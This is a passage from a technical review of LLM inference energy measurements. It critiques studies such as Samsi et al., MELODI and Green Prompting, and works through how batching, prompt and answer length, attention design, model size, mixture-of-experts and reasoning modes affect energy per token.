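Samsi and colleagues report that the V100s' processors were about 95 percent utilised, but the GPUs may have done less computation than that figure suggests. NVIDIA defines the GPU utilisation reported by NVML as the percentage of time during which at least one program was running on the GPU. If the DCGM figure in the paper is of this kind, a GPU that spends most of its time waiting for data from other GPUs could still show 95 percent utilisation.

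The GPUs probably spent a lot of time waiting. When several GPUs split each layer of a model, they have to combine their partial results twice per layer, and each GPU stalls until the exchange is complete (*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network*, 2026). These exchanges can take 30 to 40 percent of decode time, according to *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026).

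On the SuperCloud, the GPUs may have spent much longer exchanging data than reading the model's weights. LLaMA 65B has 80 layers, so each decode step needs 160 exchanges, two per layer. For a batch of 64, each exchange involves about 1 MB of data (64 × 8,192 two-byte numbers), or about 170 MB per step. The nodes had a 100 Gb/s network, but the experiments used a 25 Gb/s one, which carries about 3 GB per second. The exchanges would therefore take at least 50 milliseconds per step, while a V100 can read its eighth of the weights, about 16 GB, in less than 20 milliseconds.

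A slow network would also explain why larger batches saved so little energy. The weights are the same size for any batch, but the data that the GPUs exchange grows with the number of requests. If exchanging that data takes most of the time in each step, doubling the batch nearly doubles the time per step and leaves the energy per token about the same.

The paper's memory figures may be another sign that the GPUs spent time waiting. Maximum memory utilisation was 24 percent on eight V100s, 13 percent on 16 and 7 percent on 32. Samsi and colleagues infer that most of the memory was empty, and suggest running several models on the same GPUs. But at 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone take 130 GB, about half of the 256 GB on eight V100s. NVML's memory utilisation is the share of time the GPU spends reading or writing its memory, not the share of memory in use. If that is what the team recorded,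 the V100s' memory was idle at least three-quarters of the time, even though decode normally keeps it busy.

The power-cap test is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Lowering the cap from 250 W to 175 W reduced energy by 23 percent and increased time by 7 percent, so average power fell by about 28 percent. This is close to the 30 percent cut in the cap, which suggests that the A100s had been running near 250 W most of the time. But these four A100s were also spread over two nodes, on the same slow network and with similar utilisation figures. It is not clear why waiting would leave the V100s almost idle and the A100s near their limit.

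The other possible explanation is the way the team counted energy. They measured the first node and multiplied by the number of nodes. This is reasonable if every node does the same work, and they did split the model evenly, but they report no check against the other nodes. If DCGM recorded only one of the two GPUs in the first node, every total would be half the true value. The V100s would then have drawn about 75 W each, close to the cluster's average, and a 300-token answer would have taken 0.5 to 0.67 Wh. The paper contains no evidence that this happened, but too little detail to rule it out.

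The eight V100s could have drawn at most 2,000 W under their power cap. At the same speed, this would mean 20 to 27 J per token, or 1.7 to 2.2 Wh for the 300-token answer. The true figure is very unlikely to be that high, since GPUs do not run at full power while they wait on a network. But the figure of 3 to 4 J per token is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

### What the team left out

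Samsi and colleagues list several things they left for later work. They sent prompts in ready-made batches and did not model how requests arrive at a real service, where a GPU may be partly idle at night and have a queue at midday. They also did not use continuous batching or test quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision and so reduces the data the GPU has to read.

The researchers also did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that uses half the energy per response saves no energy if users have to ask twice, and the 7B and 65B models presumably differed in how many of the maths problems they solved. Nor did the researchers vary the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next token.

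The energy figures cover only the GPUs. The team did not meter the two CPUs and several hundred gigabytes of ordinary memory in each node, or the network equipment and cooling that the runs depended on. Their totals are therefore lower than the electricity the cluster used to produce the answers.

The researchers chose LLaMA 65B partly because they thought it resembled GPT-4 and Google's Bard in size and complexity. They could not meter GPT-4 or Bard because both were hosted models. Their result applies to one family of open-weight models, running on one university cluster with software that did not use the batching methods of a commercial service.

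## Measuring one prompt at a time: MELODI and Green Prompting

Batch averages don't show how energy use differs between prompts. To measure these differences, researchers send one request to a GPU that has no other work and record the electricity the GPU uses until the answer is complete. They can attribute the whole reading to that request, so they don't need a rule for dividing it among several.

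*Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares ways of generating several candidate answers to one question, measures a query's energy as the change in the GPU's energy counter. That figure includes the idle power that the GPU would have drawn anyway. Wang and colleagues subtract the idle power, which they record for ten seconds before each task. The two methods can give quite different results. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) found in serving experiments on three generations of GPU that idle power made up 24 to 46 percent of the energy the GPUs used while they had requests to process.

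A request measured alone also gets none of the savings from batching. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran maths problems on one H100. Llama 3.1 8B used 4.03 J per output token when it answered one problem at a time, 0.29 J in batches of 16 and 0.091 J in batches of 64. A prompt measured alone can appear to use over 40 times as much energy as it would on a busy server. Measuring prompts one at a time is therefore useful for comparing them but gives a poor estimate of the energy a commercial service uses.

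### MELODI's machines and models

Husom and colleagues published their MELODI measurements in 2024 and revised the paper in January 2026, adding models and a regression. They ran open-weight models through Ollama, a free program for using such models on one's own computer.

The team used four machines: a laptop without a GPU, a laptop with an 8 GB Quadro RTX 4000, a workstation with a 12 GB RTX A2000 and a server with a 24 GB RTX A5000. The models came from the Gemma, Phi, Llama 3, Code Llama and Qwen2 families and had between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Half of the prompt material came from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that Samsi and colleagues also used, and the rest came from Code-Feedback, a collection of programming conversations. The revised dataset has 20 combinations of model, machine and prompt set, with about 49,500 measured responses in all.

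### Energy follows the answer

Across all these measurements, energy per response had a correlation of 0.76 with the length of the answer in tokens and 0.07 with the length of the prompt.

The correlation of 0.76 understates how closely energy follows answer length, because it pools models of very different sizes. An answer of about 250 tokens used 480 J on Llama 3 8B and 8,100 J on Llama 3 70B. Husom and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each of the 20 datasets, predicting energy from answer length alone. The average R², the share of the variation in energy that the line accounts for, was 0.96, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.98. The lowest R² values, around 0.77, came from the laptop without a GPU, where the team suspects its measurements were inaccurate.

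They then fitted one regression to all the data. It predicts the energy of a response as a base amount plus a rate multiplied by the number of output tokens, where both the base and the rate depend on the model and the machine. Its R² was 0.996, but the 70B-class models use so much more energy than the others that they account for most of the variation. A formula that fits them well therefore gets a high R² even if its predictions for a 2B model are fairly inaccurate.

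Husom and colleagues also conclude that hardware matters little once the model is known, since R² falls only to 0.995 without the terms that let the rate vary by machine. But Llama 3 70B ran only on the server, and the server ran nothing else, so the regression cannot separate the model's effect from the server's. They also find that the number of parameters has almost no direct effect, but the regression already includes each model's name, which fixes its size, so adding the size cannot explain any more of the variation.

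Energy was much harder to predict before the language model answered. The team calculated 55 features of each prompt, such as word length, reading difficulty and the number of adjectives, and trained six kinds of statistical model on them. None reached an R² above 0.50 on any dataset, and on some datasets they did worse than guessing the average energy for every prompt.

Wang and colleagues argue the opposite, that prompt features can predict energy accurately before a run. They reason that the prompt predicts the length of the answer, and the length predicts the energy. They measured the second relationship and took the first from earlier work. MELODI's results support the second but cast doubt on the first, at least for simple features like these. A predictor trained to estimate answer length might do better.

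The same prompt uses different amounts of energy from one run to the next. Husom and colleagues sent "Give three tips for staying healthy" 100 times to each of seven small models on the laptop with the GPU. Qwen2 7B used the most energy per response, and its energy use varied the most. Gemma 7B used more than twice as much energy per token as Gemma 2B elsewhere in the dataset, but about the same amount per response in this test because its answers were much shorter.

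### Do 70B models use 100 times the energy?

According to Husom and colleagues, the 70B-class models use roughly 100 times as much energy per token as the 7B and 8B models of the same families. Their own dataset table does not support this. The last column here is the average energy per response divided by the average number of tokens:

| Model | Machine (GPU memory) | Average answer | Energy per response | Energy per token |
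|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Laptop (8 GB) | 255 tokens | 482 J | 1.9 J |
| Llama 3 70B | Server (24 GB) | 251 tokens | 8,136 J | 32 J |
| Code Llama 7B | Workstation (12 GB) | 685 tokens | 983 J | 1.4 J |
| Code Llama 70B | Workstation (12 GB) | 343 tokens | 11,988 J | 35 J |
| Qwen2 7B | Workstation (12 GB) | 98 tokens | 400 J | 4.1 J |
| Qwen2 72B | Workstation (12 GB) | 211 tokens | 8,100 J | 38 J |

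The large model used 17 times as much energy per token as the small one for Llama 3, 24 times as much for Code Llama and 9 times as much for Qwen2. Qwen2 7B used 1.5 J per token on the laptop, which would raise its ratio to 26, still far below 100. The team also says Gemma 7B used about ten times as much energy as Gemma 2B, but the table gives 2.3 to 2.5 times for both prompt sets and on both machines that ran the two models.

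Some of the discrepancy may come from how the figures were averaged. The paper's charts show energy per token calculated separately for each response, while the table has only averages. For example, if one answer used 100 J for 10 tokens and another used 800 J for 400 tokens, their individual figures would be 10 and 2 J per token, which average 6 J, but the total energy divided by the total tokens would be 2.2 J. Averaging the individual figures gives short answers much more weight. To raise the ratio between the two models from 17 to 100, though, short answers would have to inflate the figure for Llama 3 70B about six times as much as the figure for Llama 3 8B. This seems unlikely, because both models answered Alpaca prompts and their answers had almost the same average length.

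Model size explains only part of the factor of 17. Ollama's default download of *llama3:70b* stores the weights at about 4 bits per parameter and takes up 40 GB. If Husom and colleagues used it, the server's 24 GB GPU could hold at most 60 percent of the model. The workstation's 12 GB GPU could hold less than a third of a similar download of Code Llama 70B or Qwen2 72B. When a model does not fit, Ollama splits it between the GPU and main memory. For every token, the CPU then processes the layers in main memory, much more slowly than the GPU would, while the GPU waits and continues to draw power. The 8B model, at roughly 5 GB, fits on the laptop's GPU.

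Comparisons between models that do fit suggest that this spillover adds a lot to energy use. On Verma's H100, Qwen3 32B has four times the parameters of Qwen3 8B and used 2.7 times as much energy per token when each ran alone. Gemma 7B has about 3.5 times the parameters of Gemma 2B and used 2.4 times as much. Energy rose more slowly than size in both pairs, but Llama 3 70B, which did not fit, used 17 times as much energy as the 8B model with about nine times the parameters. On a GPU large enough to hold it, a 70B model would probably use well under 17 times as much as an 8B model, though MELODI has no such run.

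A second comparison in the paper looks like a labelling error, with one set of measurements probably listed under two model names. Husom and colleagues report that Code Llama 7B and Gemma 2B used similar energy on the laptop without a GPU, and suggest that CPUs run language models inefficiently. In the table, both models have 5,347 prompts and 1.85 × 10⁻⁴ kWh per response, and their answers average 404 and 402 tokens. All three numbers matched exactly in the 2024 version. But on the other machines, Gemma 2B's answers to Alpaca prompts averaged only 182 and 184 tokens.

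The 32 J for Llama 3 70B is also about ten times the 3 to 4 J per token that Samsi and colleagues found for LLaMA 65B. Batching could explain the whole difference, because Samsi and colleagues processed at least 64 prompts together. On Verma's H100, a batch of 64 reduced the energy per token of Qwen3 32B from 12.85 J to 0.30 J. Spillover raises the MELODI figure further, while its 4-bit weights lower it, and the 3 to 4 J may itself be too low. Neither number is a general figure for a model of this size, because MELODI measured a single user whose GPU was too small for the model, and Samsi and colleagues measured a large batch job on a slow network.

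### Green Prompting

For *Green Prompting*, Adamska and colleagues at Lancaster University used an A100, a data-centre GPU, but still sent it one prompt at a time. They tested three models of similar size, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Vicuna 7B, on three kinds of task: answering questions, classifying the sentiment of reviews and tweets, and generating text. Each task had 3,000 prompts.

The team ran every prompt under 33 configurations, 11 for each of three models, for a total of 297,000 requests. The settings included three values for the randomness of the output, three time limits, three limits on answer length and a memory option that was on or off. These add up to 11, so the team seems to have changed one setting at a time.

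Green Prompting's main results agree with MELODI's. Energy use correlated strongly with answer length (0.9) and only weakly with prompt length (0.08 to 0.19). Mistral used the least energy, averaging 547 J per request, followed by Vicuna at 700 J. Gemma used the most, 727 J, because it wrote the longest answers. Vicuna put emoticons in more than 40 percent of its replies and sometimes repeated one until it reached the token limit, which produced some of its most energy-intensive responses.

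The paper's figures for energy per token, from 0.10 J for Gemma to 0.12 J for Vicuna, cannot be right. At 0.12 J per token, 700 J would be enough for about 5,800 tokens, but Vicuna can handle only 2,048, including the prompt. Other teams have measured 4 to 5 J per token for an 8B model running alone on a data-centre GPU. At that rate, the three averages would correspond to answers of about 110 to 180 tokens, which is far more plausible.

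Sentiment analysis used the least energy, an average of 169 J for Mistral, 182 J for Vicuna and 443 J for Gemma. The models only had to answer "positive" or "negative" in a fixed format. Because each task had the same number of prompts, the other two tasks must have averaged roughly 740 to 960 J, depending on the model.

Adamska and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a prompt affects energy use more than its length does, and that certain keywords can reduce energy by up to 60 percent. They searched the prompts for 50 common instruction words and averaged the energy of the requests that contained each one. For question answering with Mistral, prompts with "explain" averaged 809 J and prompts with "classify" 313 J. However, they did not replace "explain" with "classify" in the same prompt. The two words tend to appear in different requests, and a request to classify something usually has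 a short answer.

Some of the keyword averages also rest on very few prompts. The counts in the paper are numbers of requests, and each prompt appears 11 times per model. "Analyse" has the highest average for text generation, 1,619 J with Mistral, but its count of 33 represents only three prompts. In sentiment analysis its count is 33,000, which covers every prompt in the task, so its low average of 169 J is the average for the whole task. With Mistral, "justify" has the highest average for question answering (1,041 J, from five prompts) but one of the lowest for text generation (620 J, from 271 prompts). A word that saved energy by itself would not rank so differently in the two tasks.

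### Hard tasks with short answers

If a prompt's meaning affects energy use only through the length of the answer, the effect should disappear when the length is fixed. Poddar, Koley and colleagues tested this in *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025), using ten models with up to 13 billion parameters on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. Their study includes the controls that MELODI and *Green Prompting* lack, but they mostly processed prompts in batches of four or eight rather than one at a time.

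In one experiment, models sorted tweets about vaccines either into three classes or into twelve, where a tweet could belong to several. The team padded the inputs to the same length and stopped the output after one token. Energy use differed by at most 0.5 percent. In another, models either summarised a news article or copied out its first three sentences, again with equal lengths, and the difference was at most 1.3 percent. Small differences would be expected, since these models are designed to do the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one. Poddar and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to methods in which a model reasons at length before answering, where a harder question can lead to a longer output.

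The researchers also changed the wording of prompts directly, which the keyword analysis did not do. Adding "Do not output anything else" to classification prompts clearly reduced the energy use of Mistral 7B and the Llama 2 models by shortening their answers, which otherwise tended to include explanations. It slightly increased the energy use of Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, whose answers were already short, because it made the prompt longer. With the instruction, accuracy rose by about 12 percent for Mistral and fell by about 13 percent for Llama 2 7B.

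For Mistral 7B, Poddar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between energy and input length, far above the 0.07 in MELODI, and 0.95 between energy and output length. Several features of their analysis would raise the input-length correlation. They sorted prompts by length before batching them and compared batch averages, which smooths out the variation between individual prompts. Their longest inputs were articles and dialogues to summarise, and the summaries are longer than the outputs of the classification tasks. Many of their tasks also need only a few output tokens, so processing the prompt takes up a larger share of the energy.

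In a separate experiment, the team fixed the output at one token and lengthened the prompt from 100 to 400 tokens. Energy use rose steadily, so prompt length does affect it, although differences in answer length can easily hide the effect.

### One user, short prompts, open models

MELODI's small-model figures fit well for a person using a model on their own computer, because Ollama by default processes one request at a time for each model, as MELODI did. None of the three teams measured a server with many users whose requests arrive at different times. Poddar and colleagues processed several prompts together, but in batches prepared in advance.

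Repeating a single-request test on better hardware does not correct for this. Llama 3 8B used 1.9 J per token on MELODI's laptop. With one request at a time, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B used 4.0 J per token on Verma's H100 and 4.9 J on an H200 in measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues, who generated 512 tokens from a 512-token prompt. The laptop's 4-bit weights explain part of the difference, but a data-centre GPU also draws a lot of power even when it is underused. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a 1-billion-parameter Llama on a lightly loaded H100, 61 percent of the energy was what the GPU would have used while idle with a model loaded. *Green Prompting* ran one request at a time on an A100, so its measurements probably have the same problem.

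Long prompts and long answers are missing too. Vicuna's limit of 2,048 tokens rules out a long document, and the controlled test by Poddar and colleagues stopped at 400 tokens. Average answer lengths in MELODI ranged from 98 to 685 tokens, compared with about 7,000 for the problem-solving answers that Chung and colleagues measured.

All of the models were open-weight. To estimate the energy of an answer from its length, a customer of a hosted model would also need the model's energy per token, which ranges in MELODI's table from about 0.5 J for Phi-2 to 38 J for Qwen2 72B.

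## How prompt length, answer length and model size change the energy

When a GPU answers one short prompt at a time, the energy it uses depends strongly on the length of the answer and hardly at all on the length of the prompt. This is because the GPU processes prompt tokens and answer tokens differently, which also determines when a long prompt starts to use a lot of energy.

### A formula for one request

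For a prompt of n tokens and an answer of m tokens, the energy is roughly

E = F + a × n + b × m + c × (n × m + m² ÷ 2)

- F is a fixed cost, such as the energy the GPU uses while software sets up the request.
- a is the energy to process one input token during prefill.
- b is the energy to produce one output token, apart from rereading the KV cache. Most of it goes on reading the model's weights.
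- c is the energy to reread one earlier token's entry in the KV cache.

The last bracket is the number of cache entries the model reads over the whole answer, counting repeats. It reads about n entries for the first output token, n + 1 for the next, and about n + m for the last, which adds up to about n × m + m² ÷ 2.

The formula leaves out the part of the prefill work that grows with n², which comes from every input token attending to the tokens before it. Wang and colleagues found that this part took less time than the rest of the model for prompts of up to 8,000 tokens. They cite earlier work showing that it takes longer than the rest somewhere beyond 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

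### Why an output token costs more than an input token

An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 2 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it can do about 150 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

Decoding a single request takes only one arithmetic operation per byte of weights read from memory, because each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. For OPT with 13 billion parameters, reading the 26 GB of weights takes 13 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

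In prefill, the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt. For a 400-token prompt, the GPU does 400 operations for each byte of weights it reads, so its arithmetic speed limits prefill. At full speed, the GPU processes the whole prompt in about 33 milliseconds, or 0.08 milliseconds per token.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the difference with hardware counters on an A100. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, performed about 95 operations per byte during prefill and about 8 during decode.

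Reading from memory also uses more energy than arithmetic. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) bases its energy estimates for an H100 on 0.52 picojoules per arithmetic operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from memory. At those rates, reading a 16-bit weight takes 187 picojoules and using it for one token takes about 1 picojoule. The tokens in a long prompt share each read, so an output token generated alone would use about 180 times as much energy as an input token.

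Their own estimates assume six operations per parameter per token, the usual count for training. Running a trained model takes two (*Inference economics of language models*, 2025), so their arithmetic term is three times too large. They fit other parts of the formula to published measurements, which may hide some of the error.

### Separating the phases by timestamp

Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, measured the energy of prefill and decode separately. They ran ten models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on an A10, a 24 GB data-centre GPU, one request at a time. One process read the GPU's power ten times a second while another recorded when each token appeared. They counted the energy used before the first token as prefill and the rest as decode.

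Prefill used 0.1 to 3.4 percent of the energy for short programming tasks. When the models read about 4,000 to 5,600 tokens of code and answered a multiple-choice question in at most 10 tokens, prefill used 65 to 84 percent. When they answered the same prompts with up to 300 tokens of explanation, prefill used 5 to 23 percent.

The smallest shares are rough because a prefill of 160 tokens can finish between two power readings, whereas the long prompts took more than a second to process.

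These measurements also provide a test of the formula. For CodeLlama 7B, the first and last workloads in the table give a = 0.036 J, b = 5.07 J and c = 0.00051 J, with no need for a fixed cost. Those values then predict the other three:

| Workload (CodeLlama 7B) | Average input | Average output | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function | 163 tokens | 207 tokens | 1,082 J | 1,084 J (fitted) |
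| Same, with two examples in the prompt | 593 | 248 | 1,369 J | 1,369 J |
| Same, reasoning step by step | 169 | 1,765 | 10,069 J | 9,901 J |
| Choose an answer about a codebase | 5,555 | 10 | 258 J | 279 J |
| Same, with an explanation | 5,503 | 300 | 2,582 J | 2,584 J (fitted) |

In the last row, processing the long prompt took about 200 J, and rereading it for each of the 300 output tokens took about 840 J in total. Most of the energy due to the prompt was therefore used during decode, and simply splitting the energy by phase would attribute that part to the answer.

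Answer length still affects energy use the most. Three of the ten models kept generating text after they had finished the task, and stopping them at that point saved 44 to 89 percent of the energy without making the code less accurate.

### Context length and attention design

The energy used for rereading depends on how much the model stores for each token. In multi-head attention, the older design, every attention head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, so the cache is smaller. CodeLlama 7B uses multi-head attention, and its energy per decoded token rose from 5.21 J with short prompts to 7.97 J with long ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which uses grouped-query attention, it rose only from 5.31 to 5.46 J.

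Chkir and colleagues tested this directly in August 2026. They used an A100 with 40 GB of memory, excluded prefill, and had four models generate 200 tokens after contexts of 128 to 1,800 tokens. The third column here is calculated from the models' published dimensions:

| Model | Attention | Extra cache to read, relative to the weights | Energy per output token, 128 to 1,800 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
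| OPT 1.3B | multi-head | 13% | 1.60 to 1.88 J (+18%) |
| Phi-3 Mini | multi-head | 9% | 3.70 to 4.33 J (+17%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | grouped-query | 3% | 2.33 to 2.42 J (+4%) |
| Mistral 7B | grouped-query, sliding window | 1.5% | 4.89 to 5.05 J (+3%) |

Energy rose more in the models with more cache to read, though most of the increases were larger than the memory traffic alone would explain. The time per token barely changed. OPT 1.3B took about 11 milliseconds per token, although an A100 can read the model's weights in less than 2 milliseconds, so software delays probably set the speed and hid the time spent on the extra reading.

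Chkir and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's flat result to its sliding window, which limits each token to the most recent part of the text. But Mistral 7B's window is 4,096 tokens long, and none of their texts was much longer than 2,000 tokens, so the window never cut anything off and the test could not measure its effect.

The small increases for Gemma and Mistral are also uncertain. In a second experiment with the same context length and one request at a time, Gemma used 3.67 J per token instead of 2.33 J, and Mistral used 3.93 J instead of 4.89 J.

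Context length affected energy per token much more when the GPU processed eight requests together. At that batch size, lengthening the context from 128 to 1,800 tokens raised OPT's energy per token from 0.25 to 0.62 J and Phi-3's from 0.59 to 1.44 J. Gemma's rose by 28 percent and Mistral's by 39 percent. Batching spreads the energy used to read the weights across the requests, but each request still has its own cache to read, so the cache accounts for a larger share of a smaller total per token.

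### 32,500 measurements in batches

*From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025) is the largest study of these effects, with more than 32,500 measurements covering nearly a million prompts, 155 model architectures and 21 GPU configurations, from a single T4 to 32 A100s. Only 55 of the architectures are existing models. The team made the others by changing one feature at a time, such as the number of layers in Gemma 7B. The altered models would write nonsense, but this doesn't affect the energy used when the experimenter fixes the output length.

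They rented the GPUs from Google Cloud, ran the models with vLLM and measured GPU energy with CodeCarbon. They tested each model on a grid of input and output lengths below 1,000 tokens, using single prompts and batches of equal-length prompts. A smaller set of experiments used longer inputs.

Their worked example is OPT-30B on one 80 GB A100:

| Input | Output | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
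| 100 tokens | 100 tokens | 0.0137 Wh (49 J) |
| 900 | 100 | 0.08 Wh (288 J) |
| 100 | 900 | 0.3 Wh (1,080 J) |

Adding 800 input tokens increased energy use by about 239 J (0.3 J per token), and adding 800 output tokens increased it by about 1,030 J (1.3 J per token). An output token therefore used only about four times as much energy as an input token, compared with 140 times as much for CodeLlama on the A10.

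Batching explains most of the difference. The paper doesn't give a batch size for this example, but 49 J is far too little for a prompt processed alone. OPT-30B has 60 GB of weights, and reading them 100 times takes an A100 about 3 seconds. At 350 W, that uses over 1,000 J. Many prompts must have shared the GPU, probably 50, as in several of the paper's other experiments. Its summary table, which is for two H100s, lists OPT-30B at 0.052 Wh per prompt in a batch and 1.36 Wh alone.

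The 0.3 J per input token also includes energy used outside prefill. At a realistic speed, the arithmetic for one input token takes about 0.1 J, and rereading its cache entry 100 times takes about 0.02 J. The rest probably comes from a shortage of memory. After loading the weights, the GPU has room for roughly 9,000 tokens of cache, enough for about 43 requests of 200 tokens but only 8 or 9 of 1,000. Longer requests therefore run in smaller batches, and the GPU reads the weights more often, which for 50 prompts would add about 0.12 J per input token. The three amounts total about 0.25 J, close to the measured figure.

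OPT-30B is an extreme case because it nearly fills the GPU. Across all the models that Caravaca and colleagues tested on this GPU, increasing the input from 100 to 900 tokens multiplied the energy by 2.19 on average, compared with 5.8 for OPT-30B. The same increase in output tokens multiplied the energy by 11 on average. On these averages, an added output token used about eight times as much energy as an added input token.

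The studies describe both effects as linear or nearly so. But nine times as many output tokens used eleven times the energy, so the average energy per token rose. Rereading the cache and running smaller batches both make energy rise faster than length.

The limit of 1,000 tokens is based on an earlier survey of public datasets, where even the longest answers rarely exceeded it, but reasoning models regularly write longer answers. In the longer tests, a single 50,000-token prompt to Phi-3 Mini on two L4 GPUs used only 3.25 times as much energy as a 300-token prompt. However, a prompt that long fills the cache, so the GPUs can't process others alongside it. Sending 50 such prompts at once saved almost no energy per prompt.

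### When prefill is negligible

Wang and colleagues conclude that prefill uses a negligible share of the energy. When they increased the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens and kept the answer at 256, the total energy stayed within 2 percent of 440 J. This seems to contradict the results for OPT-30B.

Much of the disagreement comes from the test conditions. The study doesn't state a batch size, but its 1.72 J per output token is about what a 7-billion-parameter model would use on an A100 handling one request at a time, after subtracting idle power. Without batching, the energy of reading the weights isn't shared between requests, so generating 256 output tokens uses more energy than processing even a fairly long prompt. MELODI's weak correlation between prompt length and energy comes from the same kind of test.

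Even so, the effect should have been visible. Processing 2,048 tokens with a model of this size takes an A100 about 0.15 seconds at a realistic speed, which would add roughly 50 J, or 11 percent. The team read the power every 100 milliseconds, so a prefill this short produced only one or two readings, which may have missed much of its energy.

They also cite the intercept of the line they fitted to energy against output length as evidence that prefill uses little energy. But the intercept is −6.5 J, and prefill can't use negative energy. The prompts in that experiment were also only 64 tokens long, so it could not have shown much about prefill energy for long prompts.

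Prefill therefore uses a small part of the total energy when a short prompt gets a long answer on an otherwise idle GPU. Its share grows large when the prompt is many times longer than the answer, or when a large batch reduces the energy per output token.

### Model size

A GPU reads more weights and does more arithmetic when it runs a larger model, so both a and b should grow in proportion to model size. They nearly do within one model family on one GPU. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on an A100, with 64 input and 256 output tokens. The energy in joules was close to 28 + 58 × P, where P is the number of parameters in billions.

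Model size predicts energy use much less well across model families and GPUs. In the data from Caravaca and colleagues, parameter count alone explains only 49 percent of the variation in energy. OPT 2.7B used more than twice as much energy as Gemma 2B on the same L4 GPU, although they are almost the same size. OPT has 32 layers and Gemma has 18, and a GPU has to process layers one after another.

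In their altered models, energy rose in proportion to the number of layers, except where the model left too little memory for the cache. Making Gemma 7B's layers much narrower saved little energy. A version with 1.1 billion parameters used almost as much as one with 2.8 billion. Very narrow layers probably leave much of the GPU idle.

Caravaca and colleagues then trained a program to predict the energy use of language models outside its training data, using the model's structure, the GPU, the batch size and the lengths of the prompt and answer. The best version was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its average error on Qwen2.5 14B, one such model, was 10.5 percent, compared with 159 percent for a linear regression. In 125 experiments with prompts of different lengths in the same batch, the random forest's average error was 13.6 percent.

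The test on Qwen2.5 14B was fairly easy, because the study also includes smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models. The predictor doesn't cover quantised models or batches of five prompts or fewer. Its training data includes no GPU newer than the H100.

### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active for each token.

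This reduces the arithmetic about tenfold compared with a dense model of the same size, but the saving in memory traffic depends on the batch. Different tokens need different experts. If the router chose at random, a batch of b requests would need on average

128 × (1 − (1 − 8/128)ᵇ)

experts per layer, by the formula in *Inference economics of language models*. One request needs 8, a batch of 16 needs about 82, and a batch of 64 needs about 126. At that point the GPU reads nearly all the weights at every step, though it still does only a tenth of the arithmetic.

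The measured savings are smaller than the number of active parameters suggests. Chung and colleagues found that the dense Qwen3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen3 30B-A3B on B200 GPUs. Wang and colleagues measured only speed, and found a mixture-of-experts model 4.56 times faster than a dense 32B model in prefill and 2.39 times faster in decode. Routing and related steps took 19 to 28 percent of the mixture-of-experts model's decode time.

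A mixture-of-experts model can also use more energy than a dense one with more active parameters. All its weights have to be in memory, which may require more GPUs. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3 235B-A22B, with 22 billion active parameters, used more energy per token than the dense 32B model.

Studies differ on the energy use of Mixtral 8x7B, which activates about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* cites TokenPowerBench's finding that Mixtral uses about as much energy per token as a dense 8B model. Caravaca and colleagues measured 0.049 Wh per prompt for Mixtral on two A100s and 0.025 Wh for the dense Llama 2 13B on one.

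On small devices the saving can disappear. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compares two models on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar equipment. OLMoE, with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, used 2.1 times as much energy per token as the dense Llama 3.2 1B. It drew less power but took much longer. The paper concludes that energy on such devices follows the total number of parameters, but OLMoE would then have used nearly seven times as much energy as Llama. Routing delays could account for much of the extra energy it did use.

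### Reasoning modes

When a model reasons before it answers, the user sends the same prompt, but m in the formula includes all the reasoning tokens.

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, a benchmark from August 2026, shows the effect on an RTX 4060 Ti, a consumer GPU with 16 GB of memory. The benchmark covers 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each answered 15 prompts three times, from "What is the capital of France?" to requests for a page of explanation. Five of the models ran with reasoning both off and on:

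| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Energy per token, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 319 J | 2,244 J | 0.62 and 0.64 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 157 J | 621 J | 0.61 and 0.66 J |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 539 J | 908 J | 0.99 and 1.00 J |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 879 J | 3,590 J | 1.87 and 1.94 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 748 J | 1,839 J | 2.44 and 2.48 J |

Energy per token hardly changed, so nearly all the increase came from longer outputs. With reasoning on, the 0.8B model used more energy per prompt than any 7B model in the test.

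Qwen2.5 0.5B used the least energy, at 98.6 J per prompt. Qwen3.5 4B with reasoning on used 36 times as much. It used about seven times as much energy per token and generated about five times as many tokens.

The 98.6 J measured for the small model is probably too low. The paper assumes that each power reading covers about 100 milliseconds, but the default on the RTX 4090, a GPU of the same generation, is a one-second average. The small model took only 1.6 seconds per prompt, so a one-second average would still have been rising for much of that time. The model's average power of 63 W and peak of 101 W fit this explanation. If it had drawn 101 W throughout, it would have used about 160 J, and the ratio would be closer to 23.

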